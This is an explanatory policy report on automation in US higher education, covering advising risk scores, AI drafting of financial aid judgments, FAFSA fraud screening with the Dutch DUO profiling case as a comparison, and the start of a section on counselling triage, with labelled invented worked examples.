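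Amir's adviser met him rather than just approving an output, and she may have wanted what was best for him. But his file was accurate and nothing in it contradicted the prediction, so she, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, had no errors to find. She could learn about his father only by asking. Amir may also be less likely to question a forecast from a professional he trusts. Once he has left, his record may train the next version of the model to predict that students who fail calculus don't finish engineering.

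Such errors can affect one racial group more than others even if the model does not use race, because other inputs, such as past grades or unpaid fees, may differ between groups. The invented figures below show how staff could miss this disparity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would complete their degree | 800 | 600 |
| Flagged as likely to fail | 160 | 400 |
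| Flagged, but would complete | 64 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of would-be completers flagged by mistake | 8% | 27% |

An adviser who kept track of her flagged students would find the flags equally reliable for both groups. Yet a student in group B who was going to complete is more than three times as likely to receive a false warning as one in group A. A university would discover this only by checking what share of the students who completed in each group it had flagged. Even then, some flagged students may have completed because the flag brought them help.

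The adviser's response matters most to a wrongly flagged student. Some commentators have worried that alerts steer Black students away from science and engineering. Rossman and colleagues found no evidence of this at Georgia State, where 16% of the Black students in the trial were taking such degrees, the same share as among the other students. Georgia State does not use race in its alerts, but Black students in the programme still had slightly more contacts that they had not initiated. They were also the group that benefited, so more alerts seem to have led to more help there.

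This result is reassuring, but it comes from one university with unusually experienced advisers. Equal shares also do not rule out that alerts moved students of every race into easier degrees. To check, the evaluators would have to compare how many students left science and engineering with and without the programme.

### The messages advisers would not delegate

Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *AdvisorX*, asked eight advisers which questions they would leave to software. The advisers, four staff and four faculty members, worked with computer science students at one private US university. AdvisorX is a generative chatbot that looks up university rules and course data, asks the student for missing details and drafts a reply. An adviser sees the draft with its sources and a note of anything the chatbot could not find, then decides what to send. Each adviser in the study reviewed drafts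 for the same four prepared questions and rated their willingness to delegate on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Type of question | Average willingness to delegate |
|---|---|
| University documents answer it directly | 4.12 |
| The sources contain no answer | 3.88 |
| The answer depends on the student's own record | 3.62 |
| The student may fail a course, and the answer needs interpretation | 2.88 |

Most advisers thought the draft for the student who might fail was accurate, but they still preferred to reply themselves. One would first have asked what had gone wrong during the semester. Another found the draft too flat for such an urgent situation. They may also have been reluctant because the question was complex, since the answer drew on several rules. With one question of each type and eight advisers, the study cannot separate these reasons. It also does not show that the advisers would have caught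 a wrong draft, because the faculty members did not know university policy well.

One adviser said the system would not help at all if someone had to check every reply. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting software answer routine questions without review, and cite research that classed 40% of common advising questions as routine. But a student in trouble may ask a routine question, and an adviser in the study said that advising sessions are sometimes the only way to get undergraduates to talk. Georgia State's course chatbot offers a compromise. It answers students immediately, and a person reads the exchange the same day.

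### Testing the score apart from the adviser

For reminders and factual questions, the evidence favours the exceptions view, provided that staff read the answers as they do at Georgia State. The gains are small, but the work takes little staff time. For risk scores, the evidence favours the proof-first view, because neither MAAPS nor the Massey evaluation shows that a score helps advisers make better choices. AdvisorX participants supported the human-decision view for students in trouble, but their preference does not show that students do better when a human decides.

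A trial could test the score by giving every adviser the same number of calls to make and varying only how each university draws up the list. The risk score would determine which students were eligible for a call in one group, a simple rule, such as a failed course, would do so in another, and advisers' own judgment would do so in a third. To detect a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 73%, researchers would need about 3,700 students in each group, so several universities would have to take part.

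To test whether risk scores lead advisers to steer students out of demanding degrees, the university could run a different comparison, giving all its advisers the same list of students but showing the scores to only half of the advisers, chosen at random. If more students left demanding degrees after meeting an adviser who had seen the scores, particularly in one racial group, the university would have good reason to hide the scores and tell advisers only whom to call.

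## Financial aid counselling and discretionary awards

Although a university can choose how much of its advising to leave to software, federal law partly determines this for US financial aid. Computers already calculate most of a student's federal aid from a formula, but the law gives a few decisions to an aid administrator, such as what to do when a parent loses a job or a student cannot safely contact their family.

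### From the form to the payment

A student starts by filing the FAFSA. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *2026–2027 Professional Judgement (Dependent)* explains that the 2026–27 form uses the family's income from 2024. The Department of Education applies a formula to that income and other data to produce the Student Aid Index, a measure of what the family can afford. A lower index means more aid, and a student at −1,500 already gets the maximum. The department sends the result to the student's college and selects some applications for verification. Identity and fraud checks can also delay an application at this stage.

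The college works out what a year of study costs and puts together an offer of grants and loans. Johnson, the aid director at Goldey Beacom College in Delaware, describes software that reads a student's record and finds the federal, state and college aid she may qualify for. He adds that many colleges still do this by hand. The aid office pays the money into the student's account once she has enrolled and the office has confirmed that she meets its academic standards.

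An administrator's judgment can change the result at three points:

| Question | What software can calculate | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Has the family's income changed? | The new index for any income figure | Which income figure fairly describes the family |
| Should the parents' income count at all? | Whether the student meets a standard test, such as age | Whether she really cannot contact them, or would be at risk if she did |
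| Should a student who failed the academic standards keep her aid? | Her grades and the share of courses she has passed | Whether the cause was serious and whether she can now recover |

### Who may adjust an award, and why case by case

The first two questions come under section 479A of the Higher Education Act. In the U.S. Code, the section allows "a financial aid administrator" to make adjustments "on the basis of adequate documentation" and "on a case-by-case basis". It requires no particular qualification and does not mention software. The administrator can change the student's cost of attendance or the data used to calculate the index and the Pell Grant, the main federal grant for poorer students, but not the formula. According to the current Federal Student Aid handbook, the adjustment applies only at the administrator's own college, and the student cannot appeal the decision to the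 department.

The circumstances must set the student apart from others. A parent's recent unemployment can qualify, but a rise in rent that affects every family in the city would not. This follows from the ban on changing the formula, because adjusting the figures for a whole group would in effect change it. The rule also bars a college from having a policy of refusing every request.

An office would therefore have a weak legal basis for programming its software to remove lost wages whenever a file contained a dismissal notice. The law comes closest to allowing this in a special rule for declared disasters and recessions, when an administrator may set a person's earnings to zero on proof of unemployment benefits. Even then, the administrator decides whether to do so, and any further change depends on the family's whole situation.

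A financial aid administrator must record her reasons whether she approves or refuses a request. An interview with the student counts as documentation, and the college may not charge for it. Before deciding, she must resolve any conflicts between documents and complete verification if the application has been selected for it.

The handbook also limits which expenses count. It says it is "unreasonable" to reduce a family's income for holidays, church tithes, utility bills or credit card bills. The formula already includes an allowance for modest living costs, about 11% of it for medical care. In one of the handbook's examples, a married student with two children has paid $4,500 in medical bills. The medical share of her allowance is $7,841, so the administrator makes no adjustment.

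### Facts that a student may not mention

An administrator can treat a student as independent, so that her parents' income no longer counts, if she cannot contact them or if contacting them would put her at risk. Estrangement and abandonment can qualify. A parent's refusal to pay or fill in the form does not, and neither does the student supporting herself. A student who writes "my parents won't help me" could be in a situation that qualifies or one that doesn't. Software that sorts requests by their wording might reject her request, but an administrator can ask why her parents won't help.

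The handbook also describes a student whose parents told him to leave when he was 14. He lives with a friend's family and might not think his housing worth mentioning. But the family could ask him to go at any time, so the handbook treats him as a self-supporting youth at risk of homelessness, which makes him independent for federal aid.

Separate federal regulations govern appeals over academic progress. Each college sets minimum grades and a minimum pace, and a student who falls short can lose her federal aid. If the college allows appeals, she can cite an illness, a death in the family or another special circumstance, and she has to explain what has changed since. NASFAA's members said in their listening sessions that students clearly use AI to write these appeals. Staff cannot assume that a student who does so is lying, but a polished letter without details gives them little to judge.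 A short conversation would often supply the missing details, though it would take staff time.

### An income-loss appeal, worked through

Luis is an invented student whose mother lost her job on 30 June 2026. In 2024 she earned $58,000 and his father earned $24,000, so his form shows an income of $82,000. She earned $29,000 in the first half of 2026. After that she received $6,000 in severance pay, and she expects $11,700 in unemployment benefits by the end of December. She hopes to find work at $40,000 a year from January but has no offer yet. His father's pay has not changed.

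The table uses invented index figures and simplifies the grant to $7,400 minus the index.

| Income used | Amount | Index | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as on the form | $82,000 | 4,500 | $2,900 |
| Calendar year 2026 | $70,700 | 2,500 | $4,900 |
| July 2026 to June 2027, with a new job from January | $61,700 | 850 | $6,550 |
| July 2026 to June 2027, with no new job | $41,700 | 0 | $7,400 |

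Software can calculate all four rows, but the documents don't settle which one to use. An officer who thinks the loss will last would choose the bottom row. Another might prefer calendar year 2026 because it relies mostly on money the family has already received. The choice between those two is worth $2,500 to Luis. To decide, the officer could ask Luis's mother whether her employer has promised to take her back, or whether anyone in her trade is hiring.

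The family also lists $6,000 in dental bills that insurance did not cover and $3,600 in credit card payments. If their living allowance is $46,000, the share for medical costs is $5,060, and the dental bills exceed it by $940. A simple program could calculate that and exclude the card payments as an ordinary living expense. But if the family paid the dentist by card, the two entries overlap, and an officer who allowed both would count part of the same bill twice. The officer also has to decide whether $940 is enough to justify an adjustment.

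In a case like this, software can safely request the dismissal letter, the last payslip and the benefits statement, and flag any conflicting dates. It can calculate the rows and, once the officer has chosen one, draft the letter to Luis. She can check each of these steps against a document or a calculation, and reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have something to compare. A general-purpose chatbot may still be the wrong tool, because NASFAA's task force warns that improperly entering federal tax information into an AI system could break the tax authority's security rules.

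### Signing a ruling that software drafted

Suppose instead that software reads the whole file, chooses calendar year 2026 and drafts a letter awarding $4,900, with two paragraphs of reasons. The officer reads the letter, finds nothing wrong and signs it.

The aid administrator seems to have approved a judgment that she had not made. Section 479A requires her to base the adjustment on the documentation, but she based it on a letter, and she may not know that other amounts were defensible. She has the authority to make the adjustment, and the file contains both documents and reasons, so the record looks like professional judgment. The statute contains no test for distinguishing approving a judgment from making one. If she had read the documents and chosen the period before asking software to word the letter, the judgment would have been hers.

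NASFAA's task force points out that an office must still document its reasons when staff use AI to draft them. But written reasons are weaker evidence that an officer thought about the case if she didn't have to write them herself. A language model can write a plausible justification for $4,900, $6,550 or $7,400, so an auditor who read Luis's file could not tell whether anyone had weighed the alternatives. A one-line note of which period the officer would use and why, written before she opened the draft, would be more convincing.

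Luis would also notice the difference if he phoned to complain. Johnson argues that people get angrier when staff cannot explain an award, and he wants administrators to understand any tool that influences one. Luis cannot take his case to the department, so the officer who signs may be the last person to look at it.

### What aid offices do with AI now

NASFAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Aid Offices* (2026) surveyed 1,233 staff at 834 institutions in January and February 2026. In the previous six months, 54% had used AI for aid work, mostly for writing. Among the 585 who answered a question about student-facing tasks, 84% had used it to draft messages to students, 38% to explain eligibility, processes or deadlines, and 23%, or about 135 people, to draft award or appeal communications. The survey did not establish whether those 135 people had decided the case before they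 asked for a draft.

Only 5% of respondents who named their tools used AI features in their aid management software, which holds students' files. Some respondents said privacy rules kept them from entering the data that would make AI useful.

Human review of AI-assisted work is often informal or absent. Only 5% of respondents reported a written policy requiring it, and 41% said their office had no formal review process. The 41% figure probably overstates the problem, because the question also went to staff who did not use AI and may have had nothing to review. Only about 4% of the people invited took part, so staff with strong views may be over-represented.

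Much of the writing about AI in aid offices still describes plans. Smith, for example, suggests spoken summaries of aid offers but says systematic use of AI remains "exceedingly rare". NASFAA's toolkit and model policy wording were still recommendations in July 2026. Among directors, 73% said their institution had not considered using AI instead of filling a vacancy. A few respondents, however, described AI agents that autonomously contact students to encourage them to file the FAFSA.

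### How often chatbots get aid questions wrong

Counselling produces no formal decision for anyone to sign, but a wrong answer can harm a student as much as a wrong ruling. In February 2025, a former aid officer writing for New America asked ChatGPT whether a student whose parents earned $54,000 would get a Pell Grant. The chatbot based its answer on the Expected Family Contribution, a measure that the writer said the government had not used for two years. Only an expert would have noticed the error. The question also left out facts that affect the answer, such as family size, so a good adviser would have asked about them first.

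The writer contrasted this with a chatbot he had helped introduce at the University of California, Los Angeles, which gave only information the aid office had vetted. But staff have to keep such answers up to date. Some staff in NASFAA's survey said their chatbots had given students incorrect or outdated information, at times contradicting what the office had told them. A few of the resulting disputes reached the Department of Education. Other offices had switched off their chatbots because hardly anyone used them.

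New America's example is a single question put to one early-2025 model, and its writer was arguing against a plan to replace call-centre staff with AI. Broader tests also found errors, though none is a good measure of current models. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (2024) found that most models tested answered 70–80% of student loan questions correctly. The College Investor, a personal finance site, checked the AI summaries above Google's search results. The summaries did well on basic questions, but many of the wrong answers concerned recent changes to student loans and financial aid.

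The closest 2026 test to one on US aid questions covers British public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute compared answers from models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o with official sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, especially on specialised questions, and the models rarely indicated when they lacked an answer. More capable models are now available, and a chatbot that searches official pages may avoid the mistake New America found, but it seems that neither has been systematically tested on US aid questions.

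Such a test should use questions that students have asked, including some about rules that changed in the past year and some that nobody could answer without more information. Aid officers would mark the replies without knowing whether they came from a generative chatbot, a vetted one or a colleague.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Suppose the university's chatbot tells Luis that he can appeal at any time, so he doesn't appeal until after he has left. The financial aid office can no longer help him with federal money, because the handbook bars adjustments for students who are no longer enrolled. An administrator also can't use professional judgment to waive a general eligibility rule for a student who received bad advice. Luis bears the loss unless the university pays him from its own funds.

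Federal rules on misrepresentation give a misled student little direct help. They cover false, erroneous or misleading statements by a college, including statements about its financial aid. A misrepresentation is "substantial" if a student relied on it to her detriment, or could reasonably be expected to. The Department of Education can then fine the college or restrict its access to federal aid. The word "erroneous" suggests that an honest mistake can break the rules, which gives colleges a reason to check their chatbots. But the fine does not go to the student, and courts have held that the Higher Education Act gives students no right to sue. A borrower can ask the department to cancel a federal loan because of a misrepresentation, on terms that depend on when she took it out, but cancellation would not replace a grant she had missed.

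A student might do better with an ordinary claim for negligent advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, but another page on the airline's website said that he couldn't. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care. The tribunal did not expect the passenger to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

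The Air Canada decision does not bind American courts, or even other courts in Canada, but its reasoning would apply well to a university's chatbot. The comparison is weaker on what the student could recover, because Air Canada could refund its own fare, whereas a university does not control who qualifies for a Pell Grant. A public university may also have some immunity from lawsuits, and any university could cite a disclaimer beside the chat window.

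None of this protects a student who asks a general chatbot at home, because the university made no statement to her. Participants in NASFAA's listening sessions described students who came ready to argue for what an AI had told them and could not be persuaded it was wrong, though those students at least spoke to someone before the mistake became final.

### Does the draft set the award?

For discretionary awards, the law supports the human-decision view. Evidence is lacking that officers make fairer awards than software would, but the statute does not require any. The exceptions view fits document checks and recalculation, where the office can verify each result. Generative chatbots that advise on eligibility should have to meet the proof-first standard, because the published tests are old or cover other subjects.

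An experiment could show whether officers who receive drafts still exercise judgment. Researchers would send the same invented appeals to officers at several universities. Some officers would get no draft, and the rest would get one of two equally well-argued drafts, which in Luis's case would award $4,900 or $7,400. If the average awards in the two draft groups differed by almost $2,500, the software would in effect be setting the amount. If the averages were close to each other and to the awards made without a draft, the drafts would do little more than save officers typing.

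## Fraud screening of student aid applications

An aid officer could consider Luis's appeal only because the Department of Education had accepted his FAFSA. Since 26 April 2026, a machine-learning model has assessed FAFSA forms for identity fraud while applicants fill them in, and the Department rejects some forms before anyone at a college sees them. A rejected form produces no Student Aid Index, so the student cannot get federal aid until someone reverses the rejection. In most cases, a person reviews the rejection only if the student asks.

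### Four levels of risk

When students create an account for the FAFSA, the Department sends their details to the Social Security Administration, which confirms that they match a living person. A thief using a real person's stolen details will pass this check. In NASFAA's April 2026 interview *OTC Inside the Beltway*, Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who heads the Department's FAFSA team, explained that the new model addresses the remaining question of whether the person filling in the form is the person named on it. The Department does not disclose which signals the model uses, to keep fraudsters from avoiding them.

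At the end of the student's part of the form, the model places the applicant at one of four levels, which Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes:

| Risk level | What the applicant experiences | What the college does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The form goes through as usual | Nothing |
| Moderate | The form goes through, with a note to the college | May check the student's identity |
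| High | She must pass a live identity check, or the Department rejects the form | After a rejection, must confirm her identity before paying her |
| Highest | The Department rejects the form and offers no live check | Must confirm her identity before paying her |

For the live check, the applicant shows a government-issued identity document and takes a picture of herself on a phone or tablet. Software assesses both immediately. She can borrow a phone, but she cannot use a school identity card or pause the session and return another day. If she declines or fails the check, she can still submit the form, but the Department then rejects it. Rejection counts omit applicants who close the form without submitting it.

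Applicants at the highest risk level get no live check because the Department is already sure they are fraudulent. Lemon-Strauss said that if one of them passed, the most likely explanation would be that the fraudster had beaten the software, so a pass "would be no new information to us". But a pass could still be informative. If 400 of 100,000 highest-risk applicants were genuine, and 95% of the genuine applicants and 1% of the fraudsters passed, then 380 genuine students and 996 fraudsters would pass. An applicant who passed would have about a 28% chance of being genuine, up from 0.4% before the check. The Department could still reasonably refuse to pay someone on those odds, but officers would have about 1,400 cases to examine instead of 100,000. It is also odd that a genuine student at this level has to rely on her college's identity check, which Lemon-Strauss considers weaker than the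 Department's own.

The Department also ran a one-time screen of the 2026–27 forms submitted before the launch. By mid-May it had selected about 300,000 of them. These applicants had already finished the form, so the Department could not check them live and left colleges to verify their identities. Colleges had handled a similar batch the year before. Carrasco (2025), in *ED Provides Update on Identity Verification Reporting Functionality in FAFSA Partner Portal*, reported that the Department was about to flag some 300,000 records for 2025–26. Lemon-Strauss promised that the 2026 batch would be the last.

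### The fraud that screening is meant to stop

Fraud rings use stolen identities to apply for aid and enrol "ghost students" at colleges, then collect the money left over after tuition. IBTimes UK's *'Ghost Student' Fraudsters Use AI and Stolen IDs* reports that US prosecutors have charged five people and that the FBI has 47 investigations open. In two months, investigators identified 830,840 potentially fraudulent student aid accounts linked to nearly $130 million in aid, though that money may not all have been stolen. One victim, Tony Rice, a cybersecurity professional in Wisconsin, learned from an investigator that somebody had applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

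Colleges have had to deal with much of this fraud themselves. In spring 2025, California's community colleges suspected that 34% of their applicants were fake, according to CalMatters (2026), and in the Sacramento district the figure was 64% even after the state had filtered the applications. Lemon-Strauss argued that it was unreasonable to expect aid offices to compete with international fraud rings that use AI. The earlier system added to their work. When the August 2025 flags arrived, an aid officer commented on Carrasco's article that the day had been one of the most overwhelming in 15 years. Moving the first check to the Department, which can compare applications from the whole country, should reduce these offices' workload.

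By July 2026 the new system had rejected more than 53,000 applications and blocked more than $212 million in payments, according to a Department official quoted by Community College Daily. That total, about $4,000 per rejection, measures prevented fraud only if every rejected application was fraudulent. The Department also claims that its recent measures together prevented over $2 billion in fraud, but Community College Daily notes that this includes aid that colleges would have stopped on their own.

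State figures suggest the problem is smaller in money terms. Even at its worst, in early 2025, fraud took less than 1% of the aid paid to California's community college students. Scammers stole nearly $5.6 million in federal aid from these colleges from January to March 2025, and the colleges reported losing just under $1.5 million in spring 2026. The new screening can explain little of the drop because it started only in late April. An official at the state chancellor's office credits better filtering and new software at the colleges. He also told CalMatters that the federal identity checks of 2025, which the Department says saved $171 million in California, made no difference there because most colleges were already doing them.

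Identity screening also misses fraud by students who apply in their own names. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Treasury Identifies $270 Million In Suspicious Activity* (2026) describes "straw students", who enrol in an arrangement that lets a fraud ring keep their aid refunds. Attendance records would be more likely than identity checks to expose straw students who use their own names.

Congress may make screening compulsory. The House of Representatives passed the No Aid for Ghost Students Act, H.R. 7892, by 249 to 172 on 10 June 2026. The bill went to a Senate committee the next day and, according to IBTimes UK, has not become law. The Department's system does not depend on the bill and is already running.

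### A review for students who ask

Colleges could begin restoring wrongly rejected students on 3 May, a week after the launch. The student contacts the aid office, and an officer confirms her identity in person or by video call. The officer records the result in the "FAA Fraud Override" field (FAA stands for financial aid administrator). The Department then issues a new record with her Student Aid Index and sends it to every college on her form. Another college can accept this result, make its own check, or reverse the override.

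Nobody has to look for rejected applicants who don't get in touch. Lemon-Strauss expects colleges to do nothing about rejected forms, and he would be "somewhat suspicious" even of a rejected applicant who contacted the college. His interviewer pointed out that genuine students will make contact because they need the money. He replied that he had no "magic answer" and that officers would have to use their judgment.

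Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) bars colleges from having a policy of refusing to process aid for flagged students they have admitted or enrolled. If such a student asks for help, the college must work with the student, and it must process the aid if it is satisfied with the student's proof of identity. The college has no such obligation to applicants it has not admitted.

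Students get this review only if they ask for it, and the notice to the highest-risk applicants may discourage some of them from asking. The notice begins "We have detected fraudulent activity on your FAFSA form" and tells them to contact their college. An 18-year-old who is the first in her family to apply might take this as an accusation or suspect that the message is itself a scam. State law is unlikely to help her, since even Colorado's new right to human review excludes fraud prevention.

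For students who do ask, the review has some strengths. The officer can compare a face with a document and ask questions, and reviewers in experiments and real services have caught more errors when they had independent information. But the officer sees only a code, not the reasons for the flag, so she can confirm who the student is but cannot tell whether the model made a mistake. Documents can also mislead her. In San Diego, a suspected fraudster appeared on Zoom with a valid-looking identity card that matched the face on screen, but staff also noticed that the account's log-ins jumped between Nairobi and Virginia.

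The Department accepts the forms of moderate-risk students and does not require colleges to act on them. A college can still choose to verify these students, and according to Federal Student Aid's *Verification Updates and Corrections*, it may delay their aid if it checks items beyond those the Department selected. A note that the Department describes as information can therefore delay money a student needs for rent, and the student may not know that a risk score was the cause.

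### Why a college may prefer not to override

The two kinds of error in fraud screening mainly harm different parties. A college that gives federal aid to an impostor must return the money, even if nothing in the record had suggested fraud. If the college turns away a genuine student, she loses her aid and perhaps her place, while the college loses only what it would have gained from her enrolment.

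Suppose Rosa, a community college student, shows a worn identity card over a poor video connection, and the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that she is an impostor. The college would gain $1,000 from having a genuine student in the class, but would have to repay her $7,400 grant if she were an impostor. If it clears everyone in Rosa's position, it gains an average of $800 per applicant but repays $1,480. Refusing them all is cheaper, although four out of five are genuine. If the officer put the risk at 10%, clearing them would leave the college better off, with an average gain of $900 and an average repayment of $740.

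The college may not openly refuse Rosa, but it decides when her proof of identity is good enough, so it can keep asking for more. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) encourages colleges to ask for several documents in higher-risk cases. One university it lists may require photo identification, a live self-portrait, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. Each extra document will stop some fraudsters but also lead some genuine students to give up. The same notice advises colleges to "use account holds aggressively", and some of the holds it describes block registration as well as payment. These are suggestions, and the Department does not formally endorse any college's policy, but an aid director worried about repayment has good reason to follow them.

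The Department will also compare how often colleges override its rejections. Lemon-Strauss said it would "take a look" at any college that did so far more than others. He acknowledged that there might be a good reason, such as a group of students the model had failed to account for, in which case the Department would update the model. This could help the Department find errors, but only if students ask for an override and their colleges are willing to grant more of them than other colleges do. If officers hold back because the Department is watching, the model will look more accurate than it is, and its developers will learn of fewer errors.

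Colleges also have reasons to help, since they need students and most aid officers chose the work because they want people to get to college. The balance may well differ between a university that would lose $30,000 in tuition and a community college that would lose very little. Override rates alone aren't enough to determine that balance, because a low rate could result from accurate screening, reluctant colleges or students who never called.

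### What the 0.4% figure counts

The Department's main evidence of accuracy comes from the system it used before April 2026, in which colleges verified the students it flagged. Community College Daily reported that only 0.4% of the flagged students were "legitimate students who took additional steps to verify their identity". That figure would exclude genuine students who gave up on verification, and so would group them with fraudsters.

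If everyone who completed verification was genuine, then

true share of flagged students who are genuine = observed share ÷ completion rate among genuine students.

The table applies this to the 180,000 people the Department flagged in August 2025. Lemon-Strauss gave that figure at a conference in February 2026.

| Genuine flagged students who complete verification | Flagged students who are genuine | Number among 180,000 |
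|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4% | 720 |
| Half | 0.8% | 1,440 |
| One in ten | 4% | 7,200 |

A completion rate of one in ten may be too pessimistic, but there are reasons to expect many genuine students to drop out. The flags of August 2025 arrived just before term. The officer who commented on Carrasco's article wrote that classes would begin on Monday and that the next day the college would drop students who had not paid. A student who needed a week to find her birth certificate could have lost her place before she found it. Others may have chosen a different college or decided not to study, for reasons unrelated to the flag.

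The 0.4% figure could instead be too high, because a fraudster who passes verification, as the San Diego suspect nearly did, is counted as a genuine student. That could be the case if most genuine students completed the process and some fraudsters did too.

The 0.4% may also describe only some of the flagged students. The earlier model scored each applicant from 1 to 99, and the Department flagged those at 94 or above. Higher Ed Dive's report of the February conference attributes the 0.4% only to applicants who scored 99. Lemon-Strauss said at the conference that the false positive rate at around 94 "felt a little too high", and that the Department planned to raise the threshold to 96. If this account is right, the share for all flagged students must have been higher than 0.4%, even before correcting for those who gave up.

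The term "false positive rate" adds to the confusion, since statisticians normally use it for the share of all genuine students whom a model flags. About 8 million students had submitted the 2026–27 form by February. If the model had wrongly flagged 7,200 out of 8 million genuine applicants, that would be 0.09% of them, even though 4% of the flagged group were genuine. If 0.4% of all genuine applicants were flagged, that would be about 32,000 students. An applicant will care about her own chance of being wrongly flagged, which is probably small, but an aid officer deciding whether to believe a rejected student needs to know how many of the rejected are genuine.

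Neither figure describes the present system, which has a live check and may use different thresholds. The present system has also had faults. The Department reprocessed FAFSA records in August 2026 because of a "fraud evaluation issue", according to NASFAA's *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue*, and announced another round in November, according to NASFAA's *ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process*. The cause of each fault matters for judging the model. If a fault rejected genuine students' forms, that would be a reason to contact those students directly, since some would already have given up. Letting fraudulent forms through would matter more to the colleges that have to repay the money.

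### Biased selection in the Netherlands

A screening system's mistakes can also mostly affect one group of students. This happened in the Netherlands, where people inspected the selected cases for more than a decade without correcting the problem.

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. A student could get it dishonestly by registering at a friend's address while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. The profile was a simple rule that scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. The rule did not use ethnicity or nationality.

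People were involved at every stage after the score. DUO's staff chose students for home visits from those with high scores. Inspectors went to the registered address, looked for signs that the student lived there, and sometimes questioned the neighbours. If their report suggested misuse, DUO could reclaim the money and add a fine, and the student could object and then go to court.

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students in a set of cases they had gathered from lawyers had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, but the report led the education ministry to stop using the profile and order an investigation. The investigation, by the accountancy firm PwC, found indirect discrimination, which means that a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Students with a migration background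 were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents, so the profile selected them more often even though it did not use their origin. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, later compared DUO's selections with aggregate data from the national statistics office. It found that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high score and to be selected for a visit.

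The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on the government's behalf on 1 March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the method was discriminatory and unlawful. The authority counted about 21,500 students whom DUO had selected for checks between 2013 and 2022, partly by using the profile. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each. It reversed the penalties whether or not a student had misused the grant, because the discriminatory selection had made the evidence unlawful.

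The inspectors could not have corrected the bias by doing their job well. An inspector checked whether one student lived at one address and did not see the students whom DUO had left alone, so she could not compare them with the students she visited. The invented figures below show what happens when misuse is equally common in two groups but DUO uses the profile to send five times as many inspectors to one of them. In this example, the inspectors detect all misuse among the students they visit and wrongly report misuse for 5% of the honest ones.

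| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misusing the grant | 400 | 400 |
| Visited | 200 | 1,000 |
| Rightly penalised | 20 | 100 |
| Wrongly penalised | 9 | 45 |
| Misusing the grant and never visited | 380 | 300 |

An inspector would find misuse equally often in both groups, in one visit in ten, so would have no reason to suspect that the selection was biased. Yet group B accounts for five-sixths of the penalties and only half of the misuse. If the inspectors made no mistakes, the 54 wrong penalties would disappear, but the imbalance among the rest would remain. DUO could have detected the imbalance by visiting some students at random and comparing who was selected with who was misusing the grant.

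If an agency also treats the penalties as evidence of where fraud occurs, the penalties will seem to confirm the profile. Staff who see 145 cases from group B and 29 from group A may conclude that the profile correctly targets group B.

FAFSA screening has an advantage over the Dutch checks. DUO's inspectors had to infer where someone lived from clothes and toothbrushes, whereas an aid officer can usually clear a genuine student completely by checking a passport. But being flagged still takes up the student's time and causes worry, and the officer's accuracy helps only students who ask for the check and have the right documents. A model that treated several applications from one device as suspicious, for example, would flag students who apply from a homeless shelter or a public library. The Department has not disclosed whether its model does this. An officer who cleared three such students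 in a month could not tell whether the model had rejected thirty more.

### Finding the students who gave up

The evidence on fraud screening favours the proof-first view. It also gives some support to the exceptions view, because organised fraud is a good reason to screen and aid officers could not check millions of forms by hand. That support is strongest for the low-risk applicants who go through without delay. But the exceptions view relies on a review to protect genuine students, and only some of them will reach it, at colleges that may lose money by granting it. Under the human-decision view, an officer would review every rejected form. This would return to colleges much of the work the Department has taken from them and leave the selection as biased as before.

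The largest gap in the evidence is the share of genuine applicants who complete verification, which the Department could estimate cheaply. Lemon-Strauss said that his data scientists want to keep selecting a very small number of applicants for verification by colleges, as a statistical baseline. If the Department picks them at random from applicants it considers low-risk, nearly all will be genuine, and the share who complete verification will approximate the missing rate. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

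That estimate might be too high for flagged students, who may be less likely to have a passport or a settled address. The Department should therefore also try to reach a random sample of rejected applicants who never contacted their college. It would have to write to an address from tax or school records, because a fraudster could have supplied the contact details on the form. The replies would show how many applicants were genuine and why they had given up. With a large enough sample, the Department could also compare how often the model rejects genuine students from different groups, which DUO failed to do for a decade.

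## Mental-health triage

An aid officer can settle most fraud flags by looking at a passport, but a counsellor has no document that can settle a suicide-risk flag, because it concerns an event that has not happened and, for nearly all flagged students, never will. Counselling centres still have to decide every day whom to see first, and software now influences that decision at several points.

### From the first call to a level of care

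At UCLA Counseling and Psychological Services, every new client speaks to a triage clinician first. The student phones the front desk, which books an assessment for the same day. She then fills in a questionnaire and the CCAPS-34, a scale that measures symptoms such as depression and anxiety. The clinician reads both before calling her to discuss what she needs and which treatments are available. The student should set aside 45 minutes to an hour.

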